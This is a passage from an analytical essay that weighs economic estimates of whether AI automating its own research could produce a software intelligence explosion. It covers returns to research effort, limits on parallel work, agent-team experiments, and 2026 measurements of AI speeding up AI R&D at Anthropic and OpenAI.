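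More data don't necessarily solve the problem. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to American productivity from 1948 to 2014 and found an r of about 0.25. But research effort and productivity had risen together so smoothly that the 66 yearly changes were worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. At the usual level of significance, the data could not even rule out the implausible hypothesis that research effort had no effect on productivity.

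In their March 2025 Forethought report on automating AI research, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used the software estimates and added a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. They thought post-training and faster ways of running models might double an estimate based on training efficiency alone, and new capabilities might double it again. Their best guess was an r between 1 and 4.

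They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the supply of chips grew throughout the period the data covers and would not grow in a software-only explosion. All three adjustments are judgements, and any one of them could move r across the threshold.

### A calculation from OpenAI's growth

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made two further estimates in November 2025. Using counts of published papers, they obtained central values above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. The highest was for language models, but the uncertainties were large. Their second method uses OpenAI's spending and staff numbers from 2022 to 2025, which has the advantage of including compute. If ε is the elasticity of research effort with respect to experiment compute, then

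growth of effort = ε × growth of compute + (1 − ε) × growth of staff.

They put growth in compute at 1.3 a year, in staff at 0.85 and in software efficiency at 1.1. These are continuous rates, in natural logarithms, and correspond to yearly factors of about 3.7, 2.3 and 3. For ε they use 0.67, from compute's share of research spending. Research effort then grows at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year, and

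r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96.

On these figures, software would almost sustain steady exponential growth if compute and labour both grew with it. In a software-only explosion, only labour grows with software. A 1% increase in the number of AI researchers raises research effort by 0.33%, so the relevant value of r is a third as large, or about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill note that the same correction brings all their estimates below 1, including those based on counts of papers.

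That result depends on two numbers that nobody knows well, so it is weaker evidence against an explosion than it looks. The table repeats the calculation for efficiency gains of 3x, 6x and 10x a year, using both the budget share of 0.67 and Ryan Greenblatt's elasticity of 0.4. Except for the two values already given, the table's values of r are calculated from these inputs and are not published estimates.

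| Efficiency gain per year | r with growing compute, ε = 0.67 | r with fixed compute, ε = 0.67 | r with growing compute, ε = 0.4 | r with fixed compute, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.96 | 0.32 | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| 6 times | 1.56 | 0.52 | 1.74 | 1.04 |
| 10 times | 2.00 | 0.67 | 2.24 | 1.34 |

With an elasticity of 0.4, software alone can sustain an acceleration if efficiency improves more than about 5.6-fold a year, and several published estimates exceed that. With an elasticity of 0.67, efficiency would have to improve more than 30-fold a year, which is faster than any central estimate in the earlier table of published rates. OpenAI's budget therefore suggests that the acceleration would die out, but Greenblatt's guesses suggest an explosion if the rate of algorithmic progress is high.

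The other inputs matter less. If OpenAI's staff grew by a factor of only 1.7 a year, as Epoch AI's counts suggest, the fixed-compute figures would rise by 10% to 23%, and none would cross 1. The figure for compute growth is probably too low, because it measures spending and chips have become cheaper. Correcting it would reduce r.

Davidson points out that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. This would add to research effort during an explosion, but it also added to effort in the past. If we count experiments instead of arithmetic operations, research effort has grown by about 1.88 a year in Ho and Whitfill's central case, rather than 1.15. This raises r for a software-only explosion from 0.32 to 0.58, which is still below 1. In this model, counting experiments never moves r from one side of 1 to the other, because it adds the same amount of growth to past effort and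 to effort during the explosion.

Scale-dependent innovations could lower all the figures further. In Gundlach's results, about half of past progress in network design and pretraining, measured in doublings, needed larger training runs. If the same were true of all software progress, efficiency would improve only half as fast with fixed training compute, and even the most favourable value in the table would fall from 1.34 to 0.67. That assumption may be too pessimistic for better data and post-training. Even so, a high rate of algorithmic progress is good evidence for an explosion only if the progress would have happened without larger runs.

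### Beyond the range of the data

Jones built his model for an economy in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. In an intelligence explosion, research effort might grow a thousandfold within a year or two. Ho and Whitfill consider the model unreliable at such speeds, partly because it has no hard limit on how much research can happen at once.

Forethought defends the general form of the model by pointing to experience curves. In many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, and for transistors and solar panels this pattern has held for decades and several orders of magnitude. This is evidence that progress can follow such a curve over a wide range. But experience curves relate costs to production rather than research, and even the fastest of these industries grew much more slowly than an automated research workforce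 might.

The model also describes what Ord calls a labour explosion, in which better software increases only the number of researchers. Unlimited copies of GPT-2 would be little use in a laboratory. Companies can use efficiency gains to train more capable models instead of running more copies, but then research effort would not necessarily grow in proportion to efficiency.

Greenblatt has estimated that a millionfold gain in efficiency might provide a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and with significantly greater ability. The extra researchers and speed multiply research effort by 4,000, so the greater ability would have to multiply it by another 250 for effort to keep up with efficiency. If ability contributed more, an explosion could happen with r slightly below 1. If it contributed much less, an r above 1 might not be enough.

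Nobody has good data on how much research a more intelligent system can do. Ho and Whitfill think that accounting for intelligence could raise or lower r. Intelligence may be extremely valuable in research, which would favour an explosion. But progress has plausibly been slower when measured by intelligence instead of efficiency, which would reduce r. Forethought's allowance for new capabilities includes only the possibility that r is higher.

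OpenAI's staff numbers and a count of papers on language would also both miss some relevant research done outside the leading companies. For example, the Transformer uses residual connections, which carry a signal past a layer of the network unchanged, and that idea owes a lot to earlier work on image recognition. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would lower the estimated growth in research effort and raise the estimate of r. But some academic ideas may not work in large models, which would make this correction smaller.

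Counting papers can also make r too high. It leaves out the rapid growth in compute for experiments, so progress that came from chips may be attributed to researchers. If a company such as OpenAI depends on ideas from universities, multiplying its own AI workforce doesn't multiply that part of research effort. Outside research would then be another input, like compute, that doesn't grow just because the company's software improves.

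### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the evidence is far too weak to justify expecting the growth that an intelligence explosion requires. He disputes a strong version of the idea, in which AI systems improve themselves until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepts that growth might be very fast for a while but doubts it would last. For example, an accelerating curve fitted the world's past population growth so closely that a well-known 1960 model predicted an infinite population by 2026, but the United Nations now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

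This is a good reason not to assume that r will keep its present value. If r is above 1, it might stay there for three doublings or for thirty, and we cannot tell which from data on human research.

Thorstad also stresses that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18, and only a huge increase in research kept the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years.

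The Jones model already includes this effect, through β, and the chip example gives a high r. If research effort had to grow 18-fold over 43 years, it grew by about 6.7% a year. Doubling every two years is growth of about 35% a year. Dividing 35 by 6.7 gives an r of about 5, close to the values of 5 and 7 that Forethought cites for two measures of computing hardware. Falling research productivity therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, as long as it falls more slowly than the AI workforce grows.

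The objection that bottlenecks and physical limits could prevent an intelligence explosion is hard to answer. If a company can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Experiments on a fixed number of chips could be that remaining tenth. The number of transistors on a chip can't keep doubling either, because the best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

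Forethought accepts that r must eventually fall to zero, when no further improvement is possible, but sees no reason why this limit should be just above human ability, since people were only the first animals intelligent enough to do science. The first AI systems that can do all AI research will also probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses before adulthood, which suggests that training could become much more efficient. These arguments make it plausible that large improvements exist, but they don't show that AI systems could find them quickly enough to keep r above 1.

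Thorstad is most persuasive against earlier philosophical arguments. Chalmers relied on a "proportionality thesis", that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supported it by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, is weak evidence about growth over a long series of improvements. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

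The philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument looks more like the Jones model. He calculates a system's rate of improvement by dividing "optimization power", the effort and skill applied to improving it, by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it. Thorstad objects that Bostrom's examples of easy improvements, such as training a system on a larger library, are plausible but don't show that difficulty would stay low for long. The same criticism applies to estimates of r, since they describe how difficult improvements have been so far.

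Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that r would be above 1, let alone stay there. But his reasons don't show that it would be below 1 either. He starts from a low probability because the strong version of the claim is extraordinary. That seems fair for a claim about a system thousands of times as intelligent as a person. It is less fair for the claim that software could make three years' progress in one year, which needs fewer doublings and might not need an r above 1.

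### A large speed-up without an explosion

Automation would greatly increase research effort at the outset, whatever the value of r. If r is below 1, progress then slows down, but from a much higher speed. Forethought gives an example in which software efficiency first doubles in a month and r is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. With an r of 3, the doublings after the first month would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

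Even Ho and Whitfill's unfavourable central case, in which r is 0.32, allows a considerable speed-up. Suppose automation multiplies research labour by a thousand while compute stays fixed. With an elasticity of 0.67, λ = 1 and no ceiling from complementary inputs, software progress is ten times as fast at first. Under the Jones equation with their growth rates, efficiency rises about 21-fold in the first year, compared with threefold at today's pace. That is nearly three years of software progress in one, but by the end of the year progress is only about 13% faster than today.

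*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a model of this kind to estimate how much progress would follow full automation. The model's four main inputs are the initial speed-up, the distance to the limits of software, how quickly returns diminish as more researchers work in parallel, and r. In Forethought's summary of the results, Davidson and Houlden give a probability of about 60% that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

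A year of progress here includes the usual gains from additional compute as well as from better software. At the twelve- to fifteenfold yearly growth in effective compute mentioned earlier, fitting three years of progress into one would require software to become between about 1,700 and 3,400 times as efficient. That is about 11 doublings, or one every 33 days. Fitting ten years into one would take 36 to 39 doublings, or about one every ten days.

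By this standard, the two speed-ups with r below 1 are fairly modest. Forethought's 30-fold gain equals about 1.3 years of total progress, and the 21-fold gain about 1.2 years. With an r of 0.7, software would reach 11 doublings within a year only if the first doubling took about five days. Davidson and Houlden's 60% probability therefore depends on either a very large initial speed-up or an r that stays near or above 1 for some time. Someone who accepts the 0.32 estimate from OpenAI's growth rates should give a much lower probability.

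Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much trust in the exact numbers. Their estimate of how far software is from its limits is especially speculative, because it comes largely from asking people how much more efficient than a human brain an AI system could become. Davidson has accepted that a much wider range would be reasonable, which would raise the estimated probability of very large explosions.

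If a company fully automated its research, the time between successive doublings would soon give some indication of r. With compute fixed, shorter and shorter doublings would suggest that r was above 1. If the second and third doublings each took longer than the one before, the speed-up would probably be temporary, however fast the first doubling had been.

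## Limits on how much research can be done in parallel

If an AI company put an unlimited number of top researchers on a problem for five minutes, they would achieve little. They would barely have time to read the code, let alone train a model to test an idea. Unlimited chips wouldn't help them either, so the compute bottleneck isn't what stops them. The Jones model, which underlies the estimates of r, leaves out this limit. In the model, more research effort always brings faster progress, so enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Even if doubling the effort sped up progress by only 41% (λ = 0.5), about 11 billion times as many researchers would fit a year of progress into the five minutes.

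### The scarcer of two inputs

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that models of automated research leave out an input. He explains that a company that doubles every input to a factory can at least double its output, because it can build the same factory again. Doubling the inputs to research may add nothing, because the second team might make the same discovery as the first, and two copies of a blueprint are worth no more than one. Extra researchers help only if a company can divide the work into different useful tasks, run them at the same time and combine the results.

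Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are an example. Another would be a simulator accurate enough for engineers to test many changes to a factory at once. The scarcer of the two inputs, research effort or the technology for using it in parallel, then limits progress. In the notation of the Jones model, this becomes

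growth rate of A = θ × min(I, P)^λ / A^β,

where A is software efficiency, I is research effort and P is the most effort that can be useful at once. However large I becomes, the growth rate cannot exceed θP^λ/A^β. Better tools raise P, but developing them also takes research.

Trammell thinks P has usually risen fast enough that researchers were the scarcer input. If so, we can learn something about r from historical data but very little about P, which might become the limit only after automation multiplies the number of researchers.

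### Three cases

With research fully automated and chips fixed, each doubling of software efficiency doubles research effort, and the outcome depends on how much each doubling also raises P. The table assumes that λ = 1 and that each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, which makes r about 1.71. It also assumes that P limits research from the start and that the first doubling takes a month.

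| Rise in P with each doubling of efficiency | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 25% shorter | 3.8 months |
| 1.75 times | 14% shorter | 5.5 months |
| 1.5 times | The same | 10 months |
| 1.25 times | 20% longer | 26 months |

The first row is Trammell's first case, in which parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort and the conventional result holds. In his second case, it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier (in this example, by a factor between 1.5 and 2). An explosion still happens, but later. In the third, parallelization technology improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may make that growth much faster than today's, but the growth rate doesn't keep rising. If P rises even more slowly, as in the last row,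 progress slows.

In Trammell's model, software alone can't produce an explosion if r is below 1, no matter how well researchers work in parallel. If r is above 1, whether an explosion happens depends on how fast P rises, which no one has measured yet.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) derives the same kind of threshold for a company that diverts some of its AI workers from research to other tasks, such as safety. The result also applies to AI researchers who have nothing useful to do, since they add as little to progress as those who were diverted. Losing a constant share of researchers, even half, only delays the explosion, but losing a growing share can prevent it. With an r of about 1.39, growth becomes only exponential if the lost share reaches 47% when capability has grown tenfold and 85% when it has grown a thousandfold.

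### Ten experiments in a row

One limit is that some steps have to follow others. Within a training run, for example, each adjustment to the parameters starts from the result of the previous one. More chips let a company run more experiments at the same time, but Trammell notes that shortening each experiment takes a technological advance, such as faster chips.

A project might need ten week-long experiments, where each result determines what to test next. If the researchers also need a day after each experiment to interpret the result and prepare the next test, the project takes 80 days.

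| Change | Length of project |
|---|---|
| None | 80 days |
| Unlimited agents, same experiments | 70 days at best |
| Chips that run everything twice as fast | 40 days |
| One-day experiments that are just as informative | 20 days |

Unlimited agents can eliminate only the ten days of preparation. Faster chips shorten both the experiments and the agents' thinking. Shorter experiments save the most time here, but only if their results are still correct. If one-day tests were so unreliable that it needed 40 of them, the project would again take 80 days.

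With enough extra chips, a company could also start experiments before it has the results that determine their design. Suppose it needs to run ten experiments in sequence, each taking eight days and having two possible outcomes. By running one experiment alongside both versions of the next, it could finish in 40 days instead of 80, with three experiments running at a time. Running all ten steps at once would take only eight days but require 1,023 simultaneous experiments, or more than a billion if each experiment had ten possible outcomes. This doesn't work if the second experiment continues training the model that the first one produced.

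Trammell uses a more extreme example to show why a company can't try every possible model. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. Storing them all with today's technology would take up a space so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, a 2026 case study, describes one agent that worked on a network design for several weeks. About 90% of that time was spent on training or waiting in a queue for chips, so the project would have finished only about 10% sooner even if the agent had thought infinitely fast. More chips could have shortened the queue, but the study doesn't report queueing and training time separately. It covers a single run on a single problem.

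Ord considers a minimum time for each round of research a particularly likely reason for acceleration to end. Growth would speed up while AI shortened each round, then continue at a very high but constant rate once rounds reached the minimum. That rate depends on how long the minimum is. If each round makes software 10% more efficient, weekly rounds improve efficiency about 142-fold in a year, whereas three-month rounds improve it by about 46%.

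### Coordinating copies

Other limits come from the researchers themselves. A million AI researchers need a million different useful things to do, and they have to learn from one another's results. Identical copies are likely to have similar ideas and make similar mistakes. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of thinking of the solution to a problem. If their chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. That falls to just under 10% if they form ten independent groups whose members think alike, and to 1% if all 100 think alike.

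Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. This is only an analogy, and he expects the lack of variety among AIs to become less of a problem. Developers can change neural networks far more easily than human brains, so they might eventually build AI teams that are more varied than human teams.

Coordination may be easier for AI copies than for human researchers, because copies can share context, code and experiment logs immediately, without years of training. Trammell agrees, and thinks the switch from human to AI researchers could greatly increase how many can work together. But he expects this jump to happen only once, after which P would again have to rise through further research.

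A single jump might still be enough for an intelligence explosion. Suppose that after automation P is a thousand times the research effort available, and each doubling of efficiency doubles that effort but raises P only 1.5 times. Effort would catch up with P after 24 doublings, and about 11 doublings would be enough to fit three years of AI progress into one. In that case, Trammell's limit would restrict how far an explosion went without preventing it from starting. If P were only ten times the available effort, effort would catch up after eight doublings, short of the 11 needed.

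It isn't clear that there would be more parallel work than the AI researchers could do. The rough estimate of 20 million AI researchers at OpenAI is several thousand times the number of people doing this work at the leading companies. Unless those companies could already use far more researchers than they have, the amount of research that can be done in parallel (P) would have to jump several-thousandfold just to keep every AI researcher busy.

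Sharing everything also has drawbacks. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) compares a system whose agents all read a complete shared history with one that gives each task a short, checked selection of the history. In the first system, one agent's mistaken conclusion reaches all the others unchecked, so the search can narrow too early, and agents use more and more of their budget rereading the history. However, the agents with the complete history left fewer problems with scores near zero.

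### What happens when teams grow

The largest teams in published experiments have done well on work that is easy to divide. *Agensh* (2026) had AI agents reproduce existing programs, including the document converter pandoc, in six hours. A single agent's version of pandoc passed 34% of the tests, compared with 51% for 128 agents and 55% for 1,024. Each doubling of the team added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and 1.4 points after that. Larger teams also reached a given score sooner. But because the programs already existed, the agents had less need to discover what to build.

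Results on more open-ended searches are mixed. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel helped on three of four tasks and raised the average best score on one programming problem by 21%. It brought no gain on the fourth task, which was to improve nanochat, a small language-model program. Letting agents communicate helped on some tasks but didn't prevent progress from levelling off. On one problem, a team whose agents periodically discarded their working history finished 15% ahead of parallel agents that kept theirs. *AutoScientists* (2026) found that its largest team was never the best and that its two smallest teams beat the standard team of nine on one task.

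Some of these limits may be easy to remove. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system with over a thousand simultaneous agent sessions. Agents queued for chips that were busy only about 13% of the time. Each agent reserved a chip while still preparing its program. After the developers fixed this and a few other faults, the system evaluated 3.6 times as many candidates per hour on the same chips. This is an example of better engineering raising P, although the developers never varied the number of agents to test the limit directly.

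Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents in such experiments generally help a team finish work sooner but do little to help it solve harder problems. He reads the gains as logarithmic or weaker, meaning that each tenfold increase in agents brings the same improvement as the last, or less. By contrast, he says, Chan and colleagues assume that doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

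If returns to the number of researchers were logarithmic, adding copies alone couldn't sustain an intelligence explosion. But most of these experiments measure scores, which can flatten because the remaining tests are harder or because the score is near its maximum. Logarithmic gains in a score therefore don't necessarily mean logarithmic gains in the pace of research. The evidence that today's agent teams are badly organized is stronger than the evidence about how well future teams could work.

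Formulas fitted to team results can't settle the matter either. *AIRA_2* (2026) gives a team's score as

P(N, t) = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1).

P is the score, N is the number of agents, t is the time they have, and α, β and γ are constants. The formula was chosen to have diminishing returns, so it can't be evidence for them. Its predicted score also approaches perfect as N grows for any fixed t, even five minutes. This may not matter for small teams, but it is the same mistake as in the Jones model.

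A famous success with many agents is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics in an 88-hour run, roughly a century of work for one agent. As Naam points out, we can't tell from the size of the team what the additional agents contributed. We would need to compare the result with those of smaller teams. The result also may not carry over to AI research, because mathematicians don't have to wait for training runs.

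### A test on NanoGPT

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could find the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way, then see how much that size changes with better coordination tools.

The test would have to separate duplicated work from ideas becoming harder to find, which it could do by comparing how long teams take to reach the same result. Suppose ten agents cut the training time by 1% in a day, while 100 agents cut it by 2%. If the ten agents need another five days for the second 1%, the larger team did six days of their work in one. Ten times as many agents were then six times as fast, although they made only twice as much progress that day. Most of the apparent waste came from the second improvement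 being harder to find.

Each team would also need chips in proportion to its size, since otherwise the test would measure the compute bottleneck. This makes large teams expensive to test. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), a team of 100 agents working on one programming task needed 140 advanced chips for 12 hours. The study included more than 8,000 agent runs, but it tested single teams of 16 or more agents on only four tasks, with at most five runs for each size.

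The history of the NanoGPT contest could provide evidence that is easier to get. Separate teams could have found past improvements at the same time if those improvements work equally well in any order, but people probably had to find them in sequence if later ones help only after earlier ones are in place. The Transformer experiments by Gundlach's team hint that order matters, because some modern components seemed to help much more in combination with the others.

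NanoGPT's short training runs are a serious drawback for this test. Each takes less than two minutes, so agents hardly have to wait for results, whereas a large run at an AI company can take months. The test would measure coordination well but make frontier research look easier to divide than it is. Repeating the test on a problem whose experiments each take a day would help. If large teams still had the same advantage over small ones, successive steps would matter less than Trammell suggests.

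## Whether AI speeds up AI research enough today

The feedback loop can begin before AI research is fully automated. People at AI companies already use AI systems as assistants, and if that makes them faster, the next systems arrive sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI assistance is probably the main reason. Even so, most rough calculations put the feedback well below the strength needed for a self-sustaining acceleration, though the inputs are too uncertain to rule one out.

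### Three links in the loop

Cunningham and colleagues describe the loop as a chain. Better models increase research effort, more effort improves the software, and better software produces better models. The strength of the whole loop is the product of three numbers:

loop strength = r × u × s,

where r is the returns to research effort, u is the proportion by which research effort rises when models gain one ECI point, and s is the number of ECI points that models gain when the logarithm of software efficiency rises by one. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

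They take r as 1, because efficiency, staff and experiment compute have all roughly tripled each year. They take s as 6.5, based on how ECI scores rise with training compute, so tripling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 3, or about seven points. They had almost no evidence about u, so they calculated the value it would need to be, 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to increase Anthropic's research effort by 15%.

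Suppose a new model does exactly that. With r = 1, the extra effort lets the company raise efficiency by 15% before progress falls back to its old pace, and that 15% adds another ECI point. Each gain then leads to another of the same size. If the first point leads to only half a point, the next round adds a quarter, and the gains add up to two points. A loop of that strength doubles the progress that comes from hiring people and buying chips, but the gains shrink toward zero if the company stops adding them.

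### A fourfold uplift over 16 points

To estimate the actual value of u, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its programming agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that they produce about four times as much with Claude as without it. A fourfold rise over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of 0.56.

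This result depends on how fast software improves. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold and nothing else changes, r rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But the fourfold uplift applies to labour, and research also needs compute for experiments. If labour has an elasticity of 0.33, as OpenAI's budget suggests, quadrupling labour raises research effort by only 58%. With an elasticity of 0.6, which follows from Ryan Greenblatt's guesses, effort rises 2.3-fold. The table applies the formula to each case and adds a twofold uplift for comparison. Only the 0.56 is a published estimate.

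| How the uplift affects research effort | Increase in effort per ECI point | Loop strength if efficiency grows 3 times a year | Loop strength if efficiency grows 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, all of it research effort | 8.7% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| Fourfold for labour, elasticity 0.6 | 5.2% | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Fourfold for labour, elasticity 0.33 | 2.9% | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Twofold for labour, elasticity 0.6 | 2.6% | 0.17 | 0.35 |

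The only value above 1, 1.18, rests on inputs that together imply faster progress than the frontier has made. With s at 6.5, a 4.5-fold yearly increase in training compute adds about 10 points to the ECI and a tenfold efficiency gain adds another 15, for a total of 25 points a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 scored about 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, so the real increase was about 15 points a year. With a threefold efficiency gain, the predicted total would be 17. If we keep the tenfold gain and lower s until the total matches the real increase, the 1.18 falls to about 0.72. The original 1.18 would hold only if training compute at the frontier had almost stopped growing, which may be partly true of 2025.

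A better reason to doubt the conclusion is that 9% is an average. AI help with research has probably grown faster recently than at first. If the first ten points produced a 1.3-fold uplift and the last six produced the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent increase would be about 19% per point, above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also expect u to be rising. An average over 16 points can't show whether u has already passed the threshold.

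Other corrections would raise the threshold. If innovations reach their full effect only in larger training runs, software improves models less than extra compute does, and s is too high. Halving s would double the threshold to 31%. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### How much faster researchers work

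The fourfold figure comes from people's impressions. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI model. Technical workers in a METR survey reported 1.4 to 2 times. By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting a twelvefold uplift from the company's best internal model in informal polls on Slack, about double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

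Taken literally, a doubling within months would be strong evidence that u is high. If the newer model were less than 4.5 ECI points better than the older one, the increase would exceed 15% per point. But METR regards the Slack answers as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because making individuals faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR (2026) had criticized an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

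Counting code removes some of the guesswork from estimating how much AI raises productivity. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put the eightfold increase into several economic models and found that coding agents alone at least doubled researchers' output in all of them. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, so the real gain is smaller if agents write longer programs for the same purpose. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

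Epoch AI tried to measure the effort behind code changes, instead of their length, in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Contributors merged very-high-effort code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. This is another fourfold increase, but it covers only the most demanding contributions, and software engineering is just one part of AI research.

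More revealingly, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. *Research acceleration* reports median answers of 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. We can convert these answers into research effort with the elasticities already used. If compute has an elasticity of 0.67, losing 30% of it reduces effort by about 21%, so agents that make up for the loss increase effort by 27%. Agents that make up for losing 40% of the staff increase it by 18%. With an elasticity of 0.4 for compute, the two increases are 15% and 36%.

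All four are far below a fourfold increase. These are still people's opinions, and three months may be too short for a team to feel the full loss. But a researcher who had really become four times as productive should be willing to give up much more than 40% of the team to stay that way.

### How much work AI systems do

Companies have also begun to measure automation directly. Anthropic estimates with its R&D Automation Index that Claude did 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so the exact level is doubtful, but the increase is too large to be only a rating error.

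Even so, automating 26% of the work would by itself make the whole at most 1.35 times as fast, if the automated part took no time and the remaining 74% took as long as before. A bigger effect has to come from people doing the remaining work faster with AI help, or from doing more of the kinds of work that take little time with AI.

OpenAI's agents are also getting better at longer research tasks. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These later figures suggest improvement, whereas in September Ramez Naam had interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The two sets of results may not cover the same tasks. Success also varies with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching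 them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Spending on AI agents for research has grown much faster than their success. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, but OpenAI didn't publish the final share. By September, its researchers were using 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

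The level matters because Cunningham and colleagues offer a second way to estimate u that doesn't depend on surveys:

u = γ × S,

where S is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, and γ measures how much a one-point improvement in a model is worth compared with running more copies of it. Older research on trading training compute for running compute implies a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. If S is 10%, u is only 1.5% to 3%. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI, and with a γ of 0.15 no share would be large enough.

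These values of γ come from 2023 and combine studies of different tasks, so they may be too low for current agents. Rapid growth in agent spending means that research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year. If software hasn't improved correspondingly faster, r is lower and the threshold is higher. A hundredfold increase in the use of agents is therefore stronger evidence of growing research effort than of better results.

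### Whether models have improved faster

Results are a better test of whether AI is speeding up AI research enough. Across the frontier as a whole, the ECI has risen at a nearly steady rate since 2024, including the year up to September 2026. A strong feedback loop should eventually make it rise faster. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report likewise said that the company's own progress had sped up by less than a factor of two.

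METR's assessment, published in November, makes both findings partly out of date. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Using Anthropic's own version of the ECI and including three unreleased models, it found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR said the true speed-up could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

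The estimate depends on which models and benchmarks are included. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's analyses of the benchmarks and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic may therefore have been catching up with its rivals as well as moving the frontier, which would explain why the general ECI trend looks steadier. Unreleased models also affect the estimate. A system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7 without the newest of them. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise the same rate as before.

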